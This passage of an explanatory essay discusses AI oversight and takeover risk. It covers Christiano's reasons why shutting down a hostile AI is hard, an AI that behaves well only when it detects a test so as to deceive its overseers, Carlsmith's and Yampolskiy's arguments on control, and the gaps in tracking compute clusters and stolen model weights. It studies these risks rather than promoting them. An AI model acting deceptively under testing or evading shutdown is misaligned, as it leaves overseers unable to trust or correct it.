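A pause also works only if the owner can still carry it out. In his lectures, Christiano explains why shutting down a hostile AI system is harder than it sounds, and he lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons among its possible advantages. He thinks the world should probably slow down now so that it has the security and institutions to stop later if necessary. Christiano and Wiblin report that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This estimate is a personal judgement and depends on the systems' goals and abilities.

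### Dangers that need no multiplier

Human oversight can fail even when an AI system thinks no faster than a person. Fraudsters think at ordinary human speed, and they deceive people by knowing something their victims don't. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test could deceive its overseers even if it generated only ten tokens a second.

Greater ability can also defeat oversight. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarks that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, if they had the choice. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its neurons are not noticeably faster, yet the fate of chimpanzees now depends largely on people. Carlsmith adds that it is debatable whether intelligence best explains this, since culture and technology matter too. He also considers it an important difference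 that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed.

A very large compute ratio can be harmless. A computer multiplies at least ten billion times as fast as a person, a ratio at least a billion times larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees. A payroll clerk still controls the program that calculates wages, because the program has one narrow task and can't decide to do something else, and the clerk can check any payslip by hand.

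Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. This goes further than saying that control would be difficult, but it doesn't imply that all oversight is useless, since partial control may still prevent much of the harm. Only one of Aguirre's arguments, about speed and depth of thought, uses anything like a multiplier. He also argues that control pits people against a more capable opponent, and that competition pushes companies to delegate more and neglect safety, neither of which depends on estimates of how AI compute compares with the brain.

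### Large clusters are hard to hide

A large cluster makes oversight easier in one respect. A site with 100,000 H100s needs so much power and cooling that Epoch AI's researchers can estimate its computing capacity fairly well without going inside. A government can learn more because it can demand records and send inspectors. It can also find out who owns the site and who to order to stop.

This oversight of the owners has gaps. Counting the chips does not show what they are running. Epoch AI expected to have located only about half of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A stolen copy of a finished model would be even harder to find, because the example model fits on a single server and could run in an ordinary building.

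The location of the clusters also affects oversight. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group gains extreme power. Several governments would then each have some physical control over the technology, but they would have to act together to shut it all down.
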